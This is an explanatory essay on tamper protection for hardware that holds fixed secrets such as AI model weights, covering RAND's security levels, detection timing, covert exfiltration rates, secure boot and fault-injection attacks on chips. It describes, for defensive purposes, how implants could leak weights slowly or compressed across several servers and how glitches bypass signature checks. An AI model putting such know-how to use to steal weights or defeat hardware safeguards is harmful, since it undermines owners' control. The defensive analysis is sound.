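# Tamper evidence and tamper prevention for hardware that holds fixed secret data

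## What is being protected, from whom, and the kinds of tamper protection

Tamper protection is the branch of hardware security that deals with people who can physically reach a device and open it, probe it, swap a component or carry it away. Banks rely on it for the machines that check customers' PINs, phone makers for the chips that hold payment credentials, and governments for cipher equipment. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, describes methods used before electronics. Navies weighted their codebooks so that a crew facing capture could sink them, and Russian one-time pads (sheets of single-use cipher key) were made of cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously when lit. Those codebooks and pads were in use only briefly, but some modern devices hold a secret that never changes once stored, such as a root key or the weights of a trained AI model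 (the numbers it learned in training).

For example, a sealed server in a data centre might store an AI model's encrypted weight file on its disks and the decryption key in a small chip on its circuit board. Start-up firmware, the first code to run when the power comes on, checks the rest of the software before any of it can use the key. The attacker wants the weights and has good tools and an hour alone with the server.

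### Four kinds of tamper protection

Tamper resistance is construction that makes physical interference slow, costly or difficult. On the server it might be a thick steel case, or hard epoxy poured over the key chip. Tamper evidence is a lasting sign of interference that a later inspection can find, such as a seal torn by lifting the lid. Tamper detection is the device's own sensing of interference as it happens, for example with a switch under the lid. Tamper response is an automatic action on detection, usually erasing keys or disabling the device. Weingart, in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, an IBM survey from 2000, compares resistance to a bank vault and treats detection and response together, as a burglar alarm. Separating the two is useful because a sensor can work while the erasure it should trigger fails.

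Tamper prevention is the result when tamper resistance, or tamper detection with a response, succeeds before anyone reads or alters the secret.

A single part can provide more than one of these kinds of protection. Entrust makes hardware security modules, which store keys and use them internally without releasing them. In its manual *Physical Security*, the epoxy on one card counts as both resistance and evidence, because an inspector can see scratches in it. On a smaller model, the same epoxy counts only as resistance. A sealed enclosure hides it from inspectors, so the seal provides the evidence.

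Tamper evidence also depends on regular inspection, and Weingart considers an audit policy necessary for a tamper-evident system to work at all. With tamper resistance alone, an attacker who puts back whatever he removed may leave the owner permanently unaware of the loss. The two work better together. If breaking through the steel takes several days and a guard checks the seal every evening, the guard may find the damage while the secret is still safe.

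This vocabulary omits "tamper-proof" because the word does not specify an attacker. Whether a case resists tampering depends on how long someone can work on it, what tools they have, and who is watching. Tools also become cheaper over time. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*, reported exposing the working chip of a smartcard with $30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy. The ion-beam workstations that can rewire a chip cost several million dollars at the time, but attackers on a low budget could rent time on one. Anderson and Kuhn considered unsupervised access the critical question. A service engineer could have extracted the keys from the security module that banks then used for PINs in two visits, but the banks did not regard this as a problem because they kept the module under observation and controlled the visits. In a later chapter, Anderson is less confident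 in this arrangement, because a guard who does not understand the equipment cannot tell a repair from sabotage, which leaves the engineer in effect unsupervised.

A usable claim is therefore more like "this enclosure keeps out a trained technician with workshop tools for eight hours, and someone inspects it every four hours". Even a claim this specific goes out of date. Weingart held that any judgement of a physical security system must be repeated periodically, and cited FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, which was due for re-evaluation every five years.

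### What "frozen" runs together

A secret is frozen if the data stays fixed once stored. Often the data must also stay secret and cannot be replaced after a leak, but these are separate properties. The server's start-up firmware, for example, may be as fixed as the weights yet need no secrecy, since someone who reads the code gains little if they cannot change it.

A signing key is a secret number that its owner uses to mark software or messages as genuine. It stays the same while in service, but an owner who learns of a leak can revoke it and issue another. Devices that receive the revocation notice then reject signatures made with the old key. Losing a key to erasure matters even less. For example, after a tamper alarm resets one of Entrust's networked modules, administrators can restore the keys from backup with a quorum of their cards.

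A chip's root key is the starting point for its other security checks. The US government's Clipper chip, an encryption chip of the 1990s, carried a long-term device key that the maker set by fusing links after fabrication, according to Anderson and Kuhn. Such a key cannot change for the life of the chip. The owner can still discard the chip, and outside parties can stop trusting it, which limits the harm if every chip has its own key. If a whole product line shares one key, extracting it from one device compromises them all. Revoking a key does not protect files that the thief has already copied and can decrypt with it.

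Model weights are in a worse position than either, because a stolen copy keeps working without the developer's permission. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), compares published estimates of training costs, $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, with the cost of running a stolen model, which would be under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, and might infer that from the structure of the weights. The report also counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. The developer can lower the stolen model's value by training a better one, but the thief keeps all of the stolen model's capabilities.

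| Secret | Does it change? | Must it stay secret? | What can the owner do after a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Only when its owner issues a new one | Yes | Revoke it and issue another |
| Device root key | Not during the life of the chip | Yes | Stop trusting the chip, or replace it |
| Model weights | Not within one version of the model | Yes, unless the developer publishes them | Nothing that disables the copy |

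Because the data is fixed, the defender can compute a short fingerprint of it once and use that fingerprint for every later check. But memory that holds the same bits for years can retain an imprint of them. Anderson's chapter describes a security module that had run for some years on the same master keys. When it powered up, about 90% of the relevant memory bits took the values of the old keys, which was enough to recover the keys.

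### Theft of the secret and modification of the device

Confidentiality means that nobody learns the secret without authorisation, and integrity means that the data and the device remain as their owner left them. An attacker can break either one without breaking the other.

Stealing information leaves the original in place because, as Weingart points out, anyone who can see the information can copy it. After a theft, the weight file will still pass a fingerprint check and no servers will be missing.

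An attacker might modify the hardware by adding an implant, which is a concealed component that records or transmits data, by swapping a genuine part for a doctored one, or by altering the weights so that the model behaves differently on some inputs. Implants are usually used to steal secrets, but altering the weights may reveal nothing, and the harm then comes from how the model behaves. The bank engineer who makes two visits shows how modification can prepare for theft. On the first visit she disables the tamper sensors, which violates integrity but leaks no key, and on the second she takes the keys. An inspection could save the keys only if it took place between the visits.

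The remedies also differ and can conflict. An owner who finds altered weights can reload a clean copy. Anderson notes that where only integrity and availability matter, several servers can perform the same transaction and vote on the result, so one corrupted machine is outvoted. With a secret weight file, that scheme creates more places to steal the file from, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes to theft.

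Most published work on protecting weights concerns theft. RAND's study covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, but not the integrity of the model. It recommends regularly comparing systems against a known-good configuration, but only as a defence against thieves. RAND's levels therefore don't measure how well a server resists someone who wants to change the model.

### At rest, in transit and in use

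Data is at rest when it sits in storage, in transit when it moves between machines or components, and in use while a processor computes on it. Encryption protects data well in the first two states. A thief who pulls the disks out of the sealed server or taps an encrypted network link gets only ciphertext. The owner must still keep the key secret, but the key is only a few hundred bits long, much smaller than the file it protects, which RAND put in the terabytes for a frontier model. The owner could encrypt that key under another key, but the chain has to end somewhere, normally in a root key that only hardware protects.

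Data in use is different because a model must multiply its inputs by its weights to produce each token. Ordinary encryption scrambles the weights, so arithmetic on the ciphertext gives meaningless results. (Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted data but requires far more computation.) The server must therefore decrypt the weights into plaintext, meaning readable form, close to the circuits that do the multiplying.

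Some designs that appear safe expose the secret outside the protected chip. Anderson gives the example of a security chip that guards a disk-encryption key by limiting the number of password guesses. Once the user enters the right password, the chip copies the master key into the computer's main memory so that the processor can use it, and anyone who can read that memory can read the key.

Confidential computing is the main attempt to close the gap. It uses processor features that isolate data from the machine's operator and keep it encrypted in memory, decrypting it only inside the processor. Plaintext still exists, but in fewer places and behind a boundary that is harder to breach. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, although the report, published in mid-2024, called it nascent and not ready for production.

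A signing key is in use only a small fraction of the time, and every operation that needs it can run inside a module that outputs only signatures, whereas model weights on a server that answers customers all day are in use almost constantly. RAND recommended developing the equivalent of a hardware security module for machine learning, a sealed device with a narrow interface that outputs answers without releasing the weights.

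### The attackers

In 1991 Abraham, Dolan, Double and Stevens of IBM sorted attackers into three classes, which Anderson and Kuhn reproduce:

- Class I, clever outsiders, are often very intelligent but may know too little about the system. Their equipment is moderately sophisticated, and they tend to exploit an existing weakness rather than create one.
- Class II, knowledgeable insiders, have substantial specialised education and experience, potential access to most of the system, and often highly sophisticated tools for analysing it.
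- Class III, funded organisations, can assemble teams of specialists with great financial backing and the most advanced instruments. They may recruit Class II people into the team.

IBM matched products to these classes. According to Anderson, an ordinary microcontroller was meant to stop clever outsiders, IBM's early 4753 security module was meant to stop knowledgeable insiders, and its successor, the 4758, was meant to stop funded organisations. He now finds the scheme a bit dated because outsiders rent the equipment of the third class, and that class now also includes commercial competitors and university teams. The second class is less dated because it is defined by knowledge and access, which outsiders can't rent.

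RAND replaced the three classes with five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, each defined by a rough upper limit on the people, time, money and prior access behind one operation. Each capacity includes those below it. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these capacities, so a system at SL3 can likely thwart attackers up to OC3. Each security level adds measures to those of the level below, and the table lists only some of the physical ones.

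| Capacity | Size of the operation | Budget | Some physical measures at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, no prior access | $1,000 | The ordinary data centres of cloud providers |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, no prior access | $10,000 | Guards, authorised entry only, a visitor log |
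| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, no prior access; or an insider with fewer resources and significant access | $1 million | Sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices |
| OC4, standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, state resources | $10 million | Heavier guarding, a log of all access, no other devices near the equipment |
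| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, access built up over decades | $1 billion | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections |

Insiders do not fit neatly into these levels. SL2's threat model excludes them, but RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND places them at OC3 with criminal gangs because it judges that a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. Its example of an insider is a senior member of the research team with less expertise in attack than the gang. A technician who services the sealed server and knows how to alter it is closer to IBM's Class II, with lawful access, skill and good tools.

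The levels also rest on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them by attacking systems built to meet them. RAND interviewed about thirty specialists, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. The definitions reflect this disagreement. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not currently possible and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

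The framework's terms have since become common. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, reprints the definitions unchanged but renames the levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and adds a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for the techniques and know-how behind a model. Work on the top level has moved towards detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard that takes its terminology from RAND. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including AI laboratories, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, working on a technical roadmap. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an IFP essay by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

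None of this is binding, and RAND said its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Official guidance is at the drafting stage. The US standards institute NIST has released an initial public draft on the security of AI data centres, SP 800-239. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as a threat and gap analysis with basic recommendations.

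## Why finding out afterwards does not protect a secret that cannot be replaced

An owner who finds a torn seal on the server's lid learns that someone opened it. If that person copied the weights, the discovery does nothing to get them back. The argument that tamper evidence is not enough for such a secret has three premises:

1. Disclosure cannot be undone. The owner may recover a stolen disk but cannot show that no other copy exists.
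2. Inspectors read tamper evidence after the interference that caused it.
3. The owner cannot revoke an irreplaceable secret, so nothing done after a leak stops the copy from working.

If all three hold, tamper evidence alone cannot keep the secret confidential. By the time anyone sees the evidence, a copy of the secret already exists, and the owner can do nothing about that copy.

Tamper evidence was enough to protect cipher keys in transit because the keys could be replaced. The Walker family sold US Navy key material to the Russians for over 20 years, and afterwards, according to *Tamper Resistance*, engineers tried "to reduce the street value of key material to zero". They could do that with a device that resisted extraction of the key or with one that made extraction obvious. Paper keys travelled in "tattle-tale containers" designed to show tampering. If a key has not yet encrypted anything,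 a stolen copy becomes worthless as soon as the recipient discards the key. Model weights are valuable from the end of training, so there is no similar period in which their owner could discard them at little loss.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make a similar distinction for AI chips. They propose fitting each chip with a processor that checks how the chip is used and an enclosure that protects both from tampering. They consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying what the chips have done, because nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. If the enclosure must also protect secret keys, they want a tamper response that disables the chip before an attacker can extract them. The requirements differ partly because the attacks differ in scale. Bypassing a licensing restriction might require modifying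 thousands or millions of chips, but one compromised device can be enough to steal a model's weights. Inspectors who check a sample of machines will probably notice widespread tampering but could easily miss a single opened server.

The premise about timing is the weakest of the three, because an attacker can tamper with the hardware some time before the secret gets out. They may break a seal hours before reaching the weights, or install an implant that takes months to send them out. An inspection during that time could still keep the weights secret.

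### Integrity

The argument does not apply to integrity. An altered device does no harm until someone relies on it, so an owner who finds the alteration before then can withdraw the device and lose only the hardware.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) makes a comparable distinction in a fact sheet for chemical plants. It asks for continuous monitoring with real-time notice of an intrusion where an attacker might release a dangerous chemical on site. For sabotage, it asks for the ability to detect tampering before shipment, which can mean inspecting goods as they leave. Copying weights is like the release, because the harm is done once the copy is made, while altering them is closer to sabotage.

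Inspection protects integrity only if it comes before use. If someone alters the weights on Tuesday and the server answers customers until an inspection on Friday, reloading a clean copy does not retract three days of answers, although the owner can identify those answers and recheck the important ones. Removing an implant also restores the server, but the attacker keeps whatever the implant has already transmitted.

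### Deterrence

Tamper evidence can also prevent theft by deterring the thief. In its guidance on protecting nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says that deterrence works when potential attackers leave a site alone because they think their chance of success is too low or the risk to themselves too high. Its examples of deterrents include random patrols, random searches and the two-person rule, under which nobody may enter a sensitive area alone.

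How well tamper evidence works depends on the attacker. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it, from overt adversaries, who are willing to be seen. They class an AI company under domestic regulation as covert. Such a company could involve only a few trusted employees in its cheating, for fear of whistleblowers, and random inspections would limit it to tampering that is hard to detect or to tampering with a few devices it could plausibly report as lost. Tamper evidence suits covert adversaries. For overt adversaries, Petrie and Aarne turn to enclosures that disable the chip in response to tampering.

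A thief of weights may care little about being found out. The penalty deters a calculating thief only if the copy is worth less to them than the penalty multiplied by the probability that the owner finds the tampering, identifies the culprit and can reach them. Discovery also makes a stolen signing key less valuable, because the owner can revoke it, but it doesn't reduce the value of stolen weights, so only the penalty can deter their theft. A torn seal shows that someone opened the server but not who, and a foreign intelligence service may face no penalty that matters to it. Deterrence is more plausible against an employee who wants to keep their job and stay in the same country.

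It is also hard to know whether deterrence is working. The IAEA warns that the lack of any challenge to a protection system does not prove that it deterred anyone. The evidence is even weaker for data, because an unnoticed theft looks the same in the records as no attempt.

### The timely-detection condition

Engineers who design physical protection for buildings consider detection early enough only if the delay that remains after it is longer than the time needed to respond. *UFC 4-021-02NF*, a US military design manual for electronic security systems, applies this rule to "damage or compromise" of assets, so the rule covers secrets as well as objects.

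The IAEA guidance turns the rule into a calculation. An attack is a series of tasks, and at some points along the way a sensor or a guard might notice it. A sensing opportunity is "timely" if the response, counted from first sensing to the moment responders interrupt the attacker, takes less time than the attacker still needs. The last timely opportunity is the critical detection point. If there are K timely opportunities, and P₁ to P_K are the probabilities of detection at each, the probability of interrupting the attack is

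P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − P_K).

Suppose an attack on the sealed server takes an hour and guards need fifteen minutes to arrive. A sensor on the door of the hall has a 0.9 chance of detecting the attacker at the start, a sensor on the rack has a 0.5 chance at minute ten, and a switch under the server's lid has a 0.99 chance at minute fifty. The lid switch is the most likely to detect the attacker, but it does not count because the attack needs only ten more minutes when the lid opens, and the guards would arrive too late. The probability of interruption is therefore 1 − (0.1 × 0.5), or 0.95. The IAEA then multiplies this by the probability that guards who arrive in time stop the attacker. If that is 0.8, the system stops the attack 76% of the time.

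The lid switch becomes useful if it erases the key directly, because the response then takes a fraction of a second. That speed is the reason to build the response into the device.

The IAEA points out that delaying an attacker helps responders only if the delay comes after the first detection. A steel case that takes six hours to cut through gives them no extra time if the first sensor is inside it, because the attacker is detected only after cutting through the case.

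If tampering is detected only by scheduled inspections, an attacker can start just after the inspector leaves. The secret is then safe only if the attack takes longer than the inspection interval plus the response time. An enclosure that takes eight hours to breach and is inspected every four hours leaves at least four hours to respond, provided the inspector can recognise a half-finished attack. With weekly inspections, the same enclosure gives the secret almost no protection.

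Inspecting at unpredictable times stops an attacker from planning around the inspections but does not make them more frequent. If an attack takes an hour, the response takes ten minutes, and there is one inspection a week at an unpredictable time, the inspector must arrive during the first fifty minutes of the attack to stop it. The chance of that is fifty minutes out of 168 hours, or about 0.5%. Raising it to 50% would take an inspection roughly every hundred minutes, which is close to posting a permanent guard.

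Inspections are more useful against slow attacks. The bank engineer who needed two visits might make them weeks apart, so even a monthly inspection would have a fair chance of revealing the disabled sensors before the second.

### Inspection before the key is released

An owner can also have the server inspected before there is anything to steal. The weights arrive and stay on the server only as ciphertext, and the owner keeps the decryption key elsewhere, sending it only after the server passes inspection. Anyone who opened the server earlier found only ciphertext. If they left an implant, the inspector has a chance to find it before it can record the key or the decrypted weights.

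This is an old practice with cipher equipment. *Tamper Resistance* describes how the US and UK governments supplied live keys only to accredited systems, which also kept unapproved devices off their networks.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a modern version for servers that run AI models on requests from customers' phones and computers. Apple inventories each server's components at the factory and takes high-resolution images of them before sealing the server and activating its tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, while an outside observer watches. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys only after these checks. Customers' devices encrypt their requests to certified servers, so a machine that fails the checks cannot read them. Apple also commissioned an independent examination of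 its controls over this process.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where Apple does not own the machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet, from which entries cannot be removed without leaving a trace. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation (the signed statement of what software a machine is running) relies on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker would have to defeat each vendor's hardware to fake a clean result.

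Apple's servers protect customers' requests, which are spread over many machines, so a compromised server that passed inspection would expose only the requests it handled. But a server that runs a model on its own needs the entire weights file, so mistakenly approving one such server can expose the whole secret.

Releasing the key only after inspection is the best answer to the claim that evidence always comes too late, but the device must not contain the key until the inspection is over. The sealed server keeps its key in a chip on its own circuit board, so an inspection on arrival would not help if someone had already extracted the key on the way. The inspection must also be good enough to find what the attacker left, and the inspector must be honest.

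Once the key arrives, the server holds plaintext and the timely-detection condition applies again. An owner who opens the machine for repair should therefore withdraw the key first and inspect the machine again before returning it. Between inspections, the server needs continuous monitoring. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip send a frequent "all OK" signal and that the operator investigate any chip that misses one. The signal helps the operator keep a tampered chip out of service, but Petrie and Aarne still call for the device itself to delete its data and keys when it detects tampering.

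### Slow leaks

Stealing a large file takes time, so an inspection can interrupt the theft. Suppose an implant in the server reads the plaintext weights and sends them out over a hidden channel at 1 megabit per second, perhaps by radio or mixed into ordinary network traffic. A one-terabyte file is 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. If an inspector finds the implant after seven days, it has sent about 7.6% of the file. Sending the rest would take more than 85 days, and unplugging the server takes minutes, so the discovery easily meets the timely-detection condition.

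A 256-bit key leaves over the same channel in about a quarter of a millisecond.

| Speed of the hidden channel | Time to send 1 terabyte of weights | Share gone after seven days | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years | 0.0076% | A quarter of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days | 7.6% | A quarter of a millisecond |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 2.2 hours | All of it | A quarter of a microsecond |

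The time needed to steal the weights depends heavily on the speed of the channel. At about 13 megabits per second, an attacker can copy out the whole file within a week. Enforcing a limit on outbound data makes slower speeds more plausible, but an attacker can get round a per-server limit by using several servers. Fourteen implants in fourteen servers, each sending a different part of the file at 1 megabit per second, would finish in under seven days.

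Repeating the inspections makes up for some of their weakness. Thirteen weekly inspections fall within the 93 days. If each has a 50% chance of finding the implant, independently of the others, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5¹³, or about 99.99%. On average, the implant transmits for two weeks before it is found, which is long enough to send about 15% of the file. Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because an implant of a kind that the inspectors cannot recognise will pass all thirteen inspections.

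The file's size also does not delay an attacker who already has an encrypted copy. They might have taken it from a discarded disk or a backup, or recorded it as it crossed a network. An owner who trusts the encryption may have guarded those copies lightly. The implant then only has to send the key, which takes too little time for any practical inspection schedule to interrupt.

Cryptographers have tried to remove this shortcut. *Revisiting Shared Data Protection Against Key Exposure* (Kapusta, Rambaud and Memmi, 2019) proposes ways to spread encrypted data over several storage sites so that an attacker who has the key still needs the contents of every site. This would help against someone who stole one disk and later obtained the key, but not against an implant in the server that runs the model, because that server must bring all the pieces together.

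Big-key cryptography instead makes the secret key so large that it is hard to smuggle out. *IBE with Incompressible Master Secret and Small Identity Secrets* (2022) applies the idea to identity-based encryption, in which a name or address can serve as a public key. In a simpler version for ordinary encryption, the sender and receiver share a key of perhaps a terabyte. For each message, the software reads the bits at a few hundred random positions and computes a short working key from them. An attacker who has smuggled out a tenth of the big key lacks most of those bits, so they cannot compute the working key.

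The method suits a stream of messages better than a file that never changes. If the owner encrypts the weights once under one working key, an implant can leak that short key instead of the terabyte of weights. Splitting the file into a million blocks with separate working keys helps only slightly, since an implant sending 1 megabit per second could leak a million 256-bit keys in a little over four minutes. Frequent inspection may protect the bulk of a weight file, but any short key that unlocks it needs tamper prevention.

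### What a partial copy is worth

Stopping the leak at 7.6% is a success only if that part of the file is of little use. In most current language models, every word fragment passes through a long sequence of layers, each with its own weights. A thief who has only the first few layers cannot run the model. They may still learn something about its design, and could try to train replacements for the missing layers, which is easier when fewer are missing.

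Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, and Petrie and Aarne note that it uses 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each token. A thief with 7.6% of the file would still not have a working model, because the parameters in use change from token to token and from layer to layer. A thief who could choose what to send might do better by taking the parts that matter most for one narrow task, but it is uncertain how much of the model's ability would survive.

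Compression is a more serious problem for the defender. Developers routinely shrink models by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, often with only a modest loss of quality. An implant with enough computing power could do the same before transmitting. The complete rounded copy would be a quarter of the size and take about 23 days to send, so the implant would have sent about 30% of it by the inspection on day seven. The defender should therefore base the calculation on the smallest copy still worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the file on the disk.

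Partial leaks also add up, because the weights do not change. If an inspector removes an implant after a week, another installed a year later can continue where the first stopped, even on a different server, as long as both servers hold the same version of the model. At 1 megabit per second, fourteen one-week leaks would complete the uncompressed file, even if inspectors found every implant on schedule. An owner who relies on inspection to limit leaks has to keep a running total of the data leaked for each version of the model, including an estimate for implants that nobody found.

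## Fused and unalterable firmware

An attacker may not have to open the sealed server's key chip, because someone who replaces the start-up firmware can make the server decrypt the weights. Chip makers counter this by fixing a processor's first code and first keys in the silicon, where software cannot rewrite them.

### How a chip fixes its first code and keys

When a processor powers on, it starts executing instructions at an address wired into it. On a secure chip, that address leads to mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents are part of the chip's physical layout. The factory prints each layer of a chip through a patterned plate called a mask, and the pattern determines whether each memory cell reads as 0 or 1. Every chip made from the same masks holds the same code in its ROM.

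Mask ROM cannot hold data that differs from chip to chip, such as a device key, so makers store that data in one-time programmable memory, built from electrical fuses or antifuses. A fuse is a thin conducting link that a strong current breaks. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and a high voltage makes it conduct. In *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) traced the antifuses in Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. Each bit is a transistor with a very thin layer of oxide at one end. To write a 1, the chip applies enough voltage to punch a permanent hole through the oxide, so the bit cannot return to 0. To read the bit, the chip applies a lower voltage and senses whether current flows through the oxide.

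The permanent part can be small because digital signatures extend its reach. The firmware's owner keeps a private signing key, and the chip uses the matching public key to check signatures. The public key need not be secret, but an attacker who could substitute their own would be able to approve their own firmware. The owner therefore computes a hash of the public key (a fixed-length fingerprint, here 256 bits) and burns it into the fuses. A typical start-up then runs as follows:

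1. The ROM code copies the next piece of firmware, with its signature and public key, from flash memory (ordinary rewritable storage) into the processor's internal memory.
2. It hashes the public key and compares the result with the fuses.
3. It uses the public key to check the signature on the firmware.
4. It compares the firmware's version number with the lowest version the chip still accepts.
5. If every check passes, the processor runs the firmware, which checks the next stage in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.

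A chip that loads firmware from external flash has to copy it into internal memory before checking its signature. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) warns that an attacker with physical access to the board could otherwise wire in a second flash chip and switch to it after the original passes the signature check.

The version check prevents downgrades. An old release keeps its valid signature after someone finds a security hole in it, so without this check an attacker could reinstall the old release and exploit the hole. Makers often build the version counter from fuses and burn one more each time they retire a vulnerable release, so a counter made of 32 fuses can advance only 32 times.

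Debug ports let engineers halt a processor and read its memory during development. This access would bypass all five steps, so the ports need to be secured separately. The RP2350 ships with its debug port enabled, and the customer burns fuses to disable it before selling a product.

### Unalterable firmware and signed firmware

Nobody can change mask ROM after manufacture, so the maker has to produce new chips to correct an error. The later stages of firmware usually sit in flash, which anyone with the right access can overwrite. The chip will run only a version with a valid signature, so an attacker who overwrites the flash with junk data stops the server from starting but learns nothing. If a thief steals the signing key, or an employee misuses it, every chip will accept the resulting update as genuine.

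An attacker who cannot restore a burned fuse may still be able to change the stored data by burning more fuses. Raspberry Pi therefore designed the RP2350 so that a bit marking a signing key as invalid overrides the bit marking it as valid. Burning more fuses can revoke a key but cannot reinstate one. The company recommends marking unused key slots as invalid too, so that nobody can add a key later.

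It may be possible to change the fuse settings of Nvidia's GA100, the chip in its A100 data-centre accelerator, after it leaves the factory. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher known as Kate disturbed the chip's power supply during start-up and reports burning fuses that Nvidia had locked. This re-enabled memory and computing units that the factory had switched off to make a cheaper card for cryptocurrency mining. Kate argues that in a secure design, burning a fuse should only add restrictions, but on this chip it can also remove them. She needed physical access and between one and 48 hours per card. Kate says another researcher found the same flaw independently, and Nvidia has not commented publicly. She did not extract any keys, but her result casts doubt on the assumption that a chip's factory fuse settings are fixed.

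### Four claims about fixed firmware

People who call firmware "unalterable" may have any of four claims in mind:

- **The code is unalterable.** Nobody can change the stored instructions.
- **The code is correct.** The instructions contain no mistake that an attacker can use.
- **The code is what executes.** The processor carries out those instructions, in order, every time it starts.
- **The stored key is unreadable.** Nobody can get the secret bits out of the chip.

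Unalterable firmware can still contain exploitable flaws. In September 2019, a researcher using the name axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips, used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. The ROM's USB code contained a memory-handling mistake that let anyone with the phone and a cable run unsigned code. Because the ROM could not be changed, Apple could correct the mistake only in new chips, and every affected phone already sold kept the flaw.

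The fixed ROM also limited the attacker, because checkm8 could not write itself into it. The exploit's effect ended when the phone restarted, and the attacker had to connect the cable again. On models with a separate security processor, the exploit did not reveal the user's passcode, which the phone needs to decrypt most personal data. This arrangement protects an unattended server less, because nobody types in a passcode when it starts. If the server's key chip releases the key after any start-up that appears genuine, an attacker who controls the ROM stage can imitate one and get the key.

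### Disturbing the start-up check

Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes a contest the company ran to attack its RP2350 chip. Contestants had to recover a 128-bit secret from the antifuse memory of an RP2350 with secure start-up enabled and debug access locked. In August 2024 the company offered $10,000 to the first person to succeed within a month. Nobody did, so it extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize. In January 2025 it announced four valid entries, all of which required physical access, and paid $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security firm Raspberry Pi had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack outside the contest.

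Four of the five attacks used fault injection, in which the attacker briefly disturbs a chip so that it skips an instruction or misreads a value. The ROM still contains the right instructions, but the processor does not carry them out as written.

| Attack | Method | Result | Status in the A4 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupting power to the antifuse memory | The debug port and disabled processor cores came back on | Fixed |
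| Marius Muench | A brief drop in supply voltage | The chip ran unsigned code | Fixed |
| Kévin Courdesses | A laser pulse on the exposed back of the chip | Unsigned code passed the signature check | Fixed |
| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses | A locked part of the antifuse memory became readable | Fixed |
| Zonenberg and colleagues | Imaging the antifuses with an ion beam | Stored bits became visible, in pairs | Not fixed |

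Raspberry Pi had prepared for such attacks by giving the RP2350 four detectors that reset it when they sense a disturbance, and a coprocessor that confirms that code runs in the right order. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper by the people behind all five attacks, reports that they broke the chip's secure start-up despite these measures. In their presentation, they explained that the detectors suit the chip's normal clock speed, while the USB start-up code runs on a slower clock. Electromagnetic pulses can affect a spot on the chip that no detector covers.

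Finding these attacks took skill and patience. Muench described spending several months on his, with many dead ends. Repeating a published attack should take much less work. Raspberry Pi also lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work and how much a laser attack costs.

Espressif introduced the ESP32 V3, a cheap wireless chip, after researchers had attacked earlier revisions with fault injection. In 2024 Delvaux, Mune and colleagues bypassed all of the V3's security features, including secure boot and flash encryption, by injecting a fault with a single electromagnetic pulse.

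Nearly a year after the RP2350 went on sale, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced the A4 revision, which fixes the four fault attacks. The company corrected the ROM by redrawing some of the chip's wiring layers, then stopped making the original version and withdrew unsold stock. Chips already inside products keep the old ROM. Their owners can block Muench's and Hextree's attacks by burning certain settings, but Raspberry Pi had no remedy for Cullen's or Courdesses's when it published the results.

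### Reading the antifuses

The fifth attack undermined the claim that nobody can read the stored key. Many chip makers believed that antifuses were much harder to read than mask ROM or flash. Synopsys, which designed the antifuse block in the RP2350, advertised its contents as "virtually impossible to detect using physical attack or reverse engineering techniques".

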